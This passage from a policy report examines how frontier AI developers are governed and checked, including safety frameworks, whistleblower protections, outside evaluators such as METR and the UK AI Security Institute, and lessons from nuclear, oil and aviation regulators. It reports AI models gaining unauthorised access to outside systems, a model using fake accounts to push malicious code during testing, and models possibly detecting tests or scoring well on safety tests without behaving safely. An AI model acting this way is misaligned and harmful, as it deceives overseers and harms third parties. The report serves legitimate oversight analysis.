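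OpenAI's framework provides for independent audits of the company's security, but not of its release decisions. The Safety and Security Committee is the closest thing OpenAI has to a third line of defense, but it has no known staff of its own. An internal audit team that reported to the committee would give OpenAI a third line and supply the committee with staff.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves releases under it and receives complaints about breaches of it. A bank would normally split those jobs. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a Risk Report without checking whether its conclusions were correct.

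Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta have the board audit committees that stock exchanges require. The AI safety frameworks they published in 2025 give internal auditors no part in decisions about releasing models.

### AI developers inside larger companies

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders thought no single company should control the most powerful AI, and they spent years trying to win legal independence while keeping Google's funding. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and that Google had ended the talks earlier that year.

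Google had little reason to agree, because it owned DeepMind and paid for most of its research. The researchers could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff later did, but the laboratory had almost nothing to bargain with. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, started with a charity, and Anthropic set up its trust three years before selling shares to the public. Founders who want legal protection for safety decisions need to secure it before they sell the company.

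Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it could delay a model for months for safety reasons without running short of cash. But chatbots compete with its search engine, which gives it a reason to hurry that a smaller laboratory would not have.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, leaves release decisions to a team of senior managers. Directors who overruled Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling stockholder, could lose their seats. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outsiders it funds through a separate trust, makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, but it has no such power over AI models.

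Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX, which Musk controls, bought xAI in February 2026, and no outside body has a known right to stop SpaceX's AI division from releasing a model.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | Outside check on a release |
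|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a charity | The Foundation | Safety committee can halt it |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC | The trust elects four of seven directors, the founders three | Trust must approve some Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | None known |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Zuckerberg | None known |
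| SpaceX's AI division | Part of an ordinary company | Musk | None known |

On paper, OpenAI has the strongest check and the three commercial groups have the weakest. It is less certain whether legal form changes what companies do. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct and concludes that structure alone does not make the companies serve the public. It finds that the arrangements cannot withstand financial pressure and that stock market listings worsen the problem, although a listing also gives activist shareholders new ways to intervene. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, published this summary on November 4, before Lévesque's full report, so it contains the conclusions without the evidence.

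Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment supports her view. But "cannot withstand" seems too strong, because OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays and Anthropic paused soon after its listing. A better test will come when a delay lasts so long that a company loses an important customer.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a European code of practice and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Under SB 53, a large developer faces penalties if it breaks its own published framework. OpenAI named the new document as its framework under SB 53, so breaking the older Preparedness Framework does not in itself break the law.

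Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "narrower, weaker version" of the old one. The two texts support this on the points that matter most for stopping a model:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous cyber capability | Halt development until safeguards exist | No explicit instruction to halt |
| Internal models | Covers major agents and Critical models | Covers them only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
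| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it sees a need and they are available | OpenAI "may" use them |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Manipulation of the public | Not a tracked risk | Included, though the approach is "exploratory" |

The first row is the most striking because the two documents describe the capability in almost the same words. They differ less on outside testers than the critics suggest, since the older promise already gave OpenAI wide discretion to decline. The new framework is broader in the last two rows. It also prohibits releasing any model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

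OpenAI (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. This reasonably explains why there are two documents, but it also confirms that OpenAI kept some of its strictest promises out of the one that California can enforce.

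Anthropic similarly describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. Any company's lawyers would probably advise the same, because a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Legislators could weaken that incentive by setting a minimum that every framework must contain, such as a rule on when to halt development.

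### What employees can report, and to whom

If executives ignore a framework, employees usually know before anyone else. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it in May 2024.

OpenAI's employees can now report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which would show whether Altman had overruled the group.

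Anthropic has an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report a breach to an executive who does not work for the Responsible Scaling Officer, and can take a complaint about that officer to a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so executives would find it hard to publish a misleading version without someone noticing.

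These are company policies, and a company can change them. SB 53 added legal protection from January 2026, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

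Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher learns that executives plan to continue developing a Critical model without the required safeguards. Continuing would violate the Preparedness Framework, but not necessarily SB 53, because the framework that OpenAI named under the law has no such rule. To be sure of protection, the researcher would need good reason to believe that the model itself posed a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to establish than a broken promise. A product engineer who noticed the same thing might not count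 as a covered employee, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects workers who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 protects neither of them if they go to a newspaper.

Even a protected whistleblower report may come too late to stop a model's release, because SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties for violations but does not let that office delay it.

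## Independent evaluators and who pays them

Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test models or review developers' safety claims. They can look for problems earlier than whistleblowers, who usually report a problem after it has happened and at some personal risk. But evaluators mostly work at the developer's invitation, so the developer decides how much they see and often has a say in what they publish.

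### Testing a model and auditing a claim

Evaluators test a model by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and recording what it does. They audit a claim by checking whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that a model is safe. The results can differ, because a developer may argue poorly for the safety of a model that is harmless.

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about the use of its model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence,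 including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

Evaluators first negotiate access with the developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In other cases, evaluators receive only documents. The developer usually sees a draft before publication and can ask for cuts, for example to protect trade secrets.

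An evaluator that finds problems can publish them but cannot make the developer fix them or delay a model. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

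### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic based the argument on eight claims, including that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the company's August report, and called the review "relatively lightweight".

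The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

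The reason the risk is low matters as much as the verdict, because a company whose safety depends mainly on its models being weak becomes less safe as they improve, unless its safeguards improve too.

METR next spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw unreleased models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests), along with data on staffing and computing power. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so the study was closer to an audit than a test.

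METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Trend in benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

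METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings all apply to well-specified tasks that a computer or a person can easily grade. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

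The assessment also showed how a public report can differ from a confidential one. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but said it had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. Brinsa reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to a doubling.

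Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

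### What Anthropic kept back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

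Companies have a serious argument for redacting methods that speed up AI progress, because publishing them could intensify the race that safety researchers want to slow. However, a company could use the same argument to hide nearly anything about its research. METR could see what Anthropic had removed and tell readers where a redaction mattered, which is much better than leaving gaps unmarked, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

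A different omission may matter more for the separation of commercial interests from safety. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on the subject. Companies often say that safety is a priority, and the share of computing power they devote to it is one of the few quantitative tests of that claim.

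Inviting METR to review its records led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic looked more carefully because it was preparing to show its records to an outside evaluator.

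### How far an invitation goes

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

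Embedded evaluators have less power than the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, though Dario Amodei had compared the two. A bank cannot send its supervisors home, and they can order it to change what it does. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, correctly objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and the October terms didn't change that.

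OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

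The terms are stricter about what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours but gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence an evaluator can get. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

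### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute can assess AI models without depending on donors or developers for money. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the science and technology department, and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before release. In late 2024, for example, it tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

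The institute depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. It has no legal power to demand a model, fine a company or delay a release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let the institute test their models before release, despite promises they had made at a summit the previous November.

A recent test shows both the value of such a body and a danger in its work. While the institute was evaluating Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute said it investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two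 explanations are that the newer models were better trained or that they detected that they were being tested.

The public would not know about that disagreement if only Anthropic had interpreted the results. But the government can publish a disagreement without being able to act on it, and a company that disliked the institute's conclusions could decline to share its next model.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

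In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client to one who finds fewer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that were badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress moved the choice of auditor from executives to independent directors and set up a board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

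METR avoids the most obvious form of this conflict by not accepting funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its money comes from donations, and some comes from governments, including a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates.

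METR depends more on companies' permission than on funding, because a donor can replace a lost fee but can't let METR into Anthropic's offices. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Jobs and friendships can create conflicts of interest too. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and argues that accounting rules would disqualify many of those staff. METR has twice told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate, which makes it hard to believe that METR simply agrees with AI companies. But the public shouldn't have to judge an evaluator's independence by how often it criticises the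 companies it evaluates.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, which gives Accenture a stake in Claude's success. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that one client may not matter much to it, but a stricter rule would bar a company's sales partners from evaluating its safety.

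### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different system over two years in 473 plants.

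The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the first group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly for the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement was not simply due to the new system attracting better auditors.

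The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. They had good reason to act once the readings were accurate, because the regulator could close a plant with very high emissions.

The experiment shows that auditors respond to who hires them, even in a case where the facts are easy to measure. Because it changed several things at once, it doesn't establish how well random assignment would work without the repeat measurements or the central fund.

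### How much of this applies to AI?

AI companies have the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor, and a central fund would work much the same way for AI audits as for pollution audits. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Two engineers can put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for this. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

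Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Perhaps a dozen organisations could seriously evaluate a frontier model, and several of them already work with more than one developer. An evaluator that offended a company would soon have to work with it again. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than random assignment.

The auditors in Gujarat also lied, and there is no evidence that METR or the British institute has done so. The problem for AI evaluators is mostly that they see too little or can't publish what they see, and paying them from a central fund would not fix that.

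When a developer redacts the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion, a second evaluator could examine that evidence in confidence and publish whether it agrees with the conclusion. This part of the experiment would be fairly easy to copy. The AI Security Institute could have done this for METR's November assessment, which would have given the public two judgments to rely on without revealing Anthropic's methods to rivals.

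### Licensed evaluators and a common fund

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market in private regulators. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private organisations to enforce it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator that did its job badly. Specialist regulators might keep up with the technology better than a government agency can. But developers would choose their own regulators, so lenient ones would win business until the government caught them.

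Assigning evaluators by lottery would stop AI developers from choosing their own. The United States Senate voted for a similar system in 2010, after credit rating agencies had given top ratings to mortgage bonds that later failed. Banks had been choosing and paying the agencies that rated their bonds, and the Senate wanted a board to assign the agencies instead. The final law asked regulators to study the idea first, and they never adopted it.

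Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues for independent evaluation at Anthropic by drawing on past corporate scandals. At Enron, Lehman Brothers and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, he writes, insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders did. He thinks Anthropic is good at writing rules but weak at monitoring and reporting its failures. In its prospectus, the company warns that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis accepts that Anthropic's governance can protect its promises, but not that it can fulfil them alone. By his reasoning, an evaluator needs to learn about failures when insiders do, so quarterly summaries would not be enough.

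Such evaluators would be easy to fund. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. A 0.1% levy on the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public would bring in $81 million, enough to employ about 160 evaluators for a year at $500,000 each. Delays to releases could cost developers far more, although the system would be meant to cause some of those delays.

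Finding 160 qualified people would be much harder. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or used to. A licensing body that excluded all of them would struggle to find anyone competent, but one that admitted them freely would let evaluators inspect their friends' work. A reasonable compromise would be to make evaluators wait before reviewing a former employer and before joining a company they have reviewed. Expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, says Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face may itself become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

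A licence could also make a weak test look authoritative, because the certificate would look the same whether the test was strong or weak. Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.6%. If dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so that the test catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

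Cotra therefore wants evaluators to focus on producing and publishing evidence before anyone tries to certify safety. Outside scientists could then check the reasoning and notice which evaluators were too lenient. A licensing system could require evaluators to publish their evidence, along with a list of what they could not examine. Apollo has promised to include such a list in its reports on OpenAI.

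## Separating safety regulators from the promotion of an industry

A licensing system for AI evaluators would need a public authority to run it. The authority's officials would have a conflict of interest if they also had to help the AI industry grow, even if they took no money from developers. Governments have often given one agency both jobs and separated them only after an accident. Until after the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, for example, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

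### Why one job suffers

Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that an agency tends to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with its other goals. For instance, Congress wants the US Forest Service both to sell timber and to protect wildlife. Rare animals are hard to find, so they are harder to count than logs. If Congress rewards the results it can see, forest managers will benefit more from selling timber than from protecting wildlife, even if they care about wildlife as much as Congress does.

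Safety is hard to measure because when an inspection works, no accident happens. Politicians control an agency's budget and can hold hostile hearings or remove its leaders. They are more likely to use these powers over a delayed project, whose backers complain at once, than over a hazard that may cause no trouble for 20 years. Regulators' careers can also tie them to the industry, since most people who train as nuclear engineers want reactors to be built, and their next employer may be a company they now inspect.

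Some statistical evidence suggests that giving a regulator other jobs harms its performance. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) compared 144 American federal agencies, using the White House budget office's scores for how well their programmes met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 48 out of 100, against 57 for the rest. The gap was still more than nine points after Carrigan adjusted for differences in budget and political leaning.

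However, the mixed agencies scored almost the same on regulation (49) as on their other work (48). If promotion simply crowded out regulation, regulation should have scored lower. Perhaps agencies that neglect safety also set themselves easy safety goals. Confusion among staff may also explain the scores. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* reports that staff in agencies with conflicting relationships are less certain how their work serves the agency's goals.

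### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, where an agency serves the industry it oversees, can happen because a rule that most citizens never notice may be worth millions of dollars to a company. Officials then hear mainly from companies, which they also depend on for technical information and sometimes for their next job.

Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies asked the US Civil Aeronautics Board for permission to start scheduled airline services between states, and the board approved none of them. It had no control over flights within California, where a ticket from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost about half as much as one from Boston to Washington, a similar distance.

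The evidence on officials who move to industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left to defend companies had generally been tougher on companies beforehand, perhaps because winning hard cases impressed future employers.

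Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to prove, because a decision that pleases an industry may also be correct, or may be what elected politicians wanted. Capture can also end, as it did when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 despite most airlines' objections. Biber adds that even an uncaptured agency will neglect goals it can't measure. A ban on regulators taking industry jobs would do little to fix that problem.

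### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: running the nuclear weapons programme, encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000) describes the pressure on the commissioners to develop nuclear power quickly. They feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States, and members of Congress threatened to make the commission build reactors itself if private companies were too slow.

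In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a more complex type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to be confident it could run there safely. Before the staff had finished their own review, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commission refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it approved construction by three votes to one. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said one commissioner in the majority, who feared that waiting would delay an important programme. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though very little radiation escaped.

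After the 1956 vote, congressional staff considered splitting the commission. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough experts. In 1957 Congress instead required the commission to publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application.

The conflict was still evident in 1971, when experiments raised doubts about emergency cooling systems and the commission hurried out interim standards to avoid licensing delays and public alarm. Walker thinks this made its critics more believable, because the commission could instead have admitted that the problem might be serious and taken time to study it. The public hearings that followed lasted 135 days.

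By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate safety regulation from promotion of the industry, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Nixon hoped that a specialised agency would license plants faster. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), on January 19, 1975, the NRC took over safety and a separate energy research agency took over development.

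Walker, who was the NRC's historian, judges that the goal of expanding nuclear power could no longer override safety decisions so easily. But in March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the signs. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Separation had removed a motive for ignoring warnings, but it hadn't ensured that anyone looked for them. The NRC then set up an office to analyse operating data and expanded its programme of resident inspectors to at least two at each site. No American power reactor has had such a serious accident since, though better operator training and the industry's own safety institute probably contributed to this.

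### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, which the Department of the Interior created in 1982, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the safety of drilling. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a spill of several million barrels of oil.

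The crew had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. The service had no rule requiring that test, and it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf.

President Obama blamed a "scandalously close relationship" between the service and oil companies. The department's inspector general had found some evidence of this in 2008, reporting that about a third of the staff in one programme had accepted gifts from the industry. But those employees sold oil that companies had handed over instead of cash, and did not inspect rigs.

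Carrigan argues that political and public preferences can also shape what such an agency treats as important. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama announced plans to open more offshore areas to drilling, and soon after the announcement he said that modern rigs generally don't cause spills. Officials who wanted much stricter rules would have had to defy the president as well as the industry.

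About a month after the explosion, the department announced that it would break up the service. A new office took over revenue collection in October 2010, and a year later the department created one bureau to lease offshore areas and another to enforce safety rules. All three still answered to the same cabinet secretary, who was also responsible for energy development on federal land.

The results were modest at first. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2016 that the safety bureau had not fully fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The Gulf has not had another spill on that scale, but such spills are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the reform worked.

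### Boeing's part in approving its own aircraft

Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air commerce in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. Biber notes that the law still required the FAA to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics" along with safety. The FAA also relied on manufacturers for much of its work. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

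This arrangement, called delegation, makes sense because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best and the FAA could not afford to hire enough people to repeat all their work. But Boeing paid these employees and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

The 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know the full extent of the change. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died.

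The FAA had clear authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and had itself estimated that without a fix the plane's software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China and the European Union had acted.

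In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also gave the FAA a say in which employees do delegated work and banned managers from interfering with them. The 737 MAX returned to service with redesigned software. In January 2024, however, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The reform had dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, not with manufacturing. After the accident, the FAA limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month.

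Developers' own staff do most safety testing of frontier AI models, an arrangement that resembles the FAA's delegation of safety checks to aircraft manufacturers. The FAA at least had the legal power to demand the results and ground the aircraft.

### The cost of separation

A regulator that politicians judge only by accidents has little reason to approve anything new. *Our World in Data* estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. If it replaced coal, it would prevent about 200 deaths a year, so a five-year licensing delay would lead to about 1,000 deaths, and politicians would not blame the regulator for them. The number would be lower for coal plants with good filters, but the regulator's incentive would be the same.

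Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, reports that many observers consider the end of the Atomic Energy Commission a major turning point for the industry. Walker agrees that complex licensing discouraged utilities from building plants. Applicants also pay for reviews by the hour, so slower reviews cost them more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing a single design for approval.

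It is much less clear that the NRC caused the industry's decline. American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, before the NRC tightened its rules in response to Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety requirements and falling productivity on building sites were both important reasons for rising construction costs. The NRC gave the Shoreham plant on Long Island a licence to run at low power, but the plant never opened commercially because New York State refused to help plan for an evacuation.

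Congress has since required the NRC, through the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to work efficiently and not to limit the civilian use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. The act also lowers fees for companies developing advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and directed the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power. The following month he dismissed one of the five commissioners.

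In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that the latest reforms are making the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission more efficient. They also warn that further changes could damage its independence and public confidence, which they believe were essential to past nuclear growth. Commissioners with a duty to avoid needless delay can remain independent, because they can still refuse a licence and explain why. The threat of dismissal is a bigger danger to their independence, because it can influence decisions without anyone having to give a reason.

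Splitting an agency can also cut officials off from useful information. Carrigan recounts that when Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve in 2010, opponents argued that examining banks helped the Fed set interest rates. They included Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman and now one of Anthropic's trustees. Congress left supervision with the Fed.

Biber describes two ways to use a second agency without splitting the first. The second can comment on the first's decisions or have the power to block them. A government could therefore let its business department argue for the benefits of releasing new AI models faster while a safety regulator made the decision. A veto protects safety better than a right to comment, but Biber warns that it can lead to more lawsuits and delay.

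### Five criteria for an independent regulator

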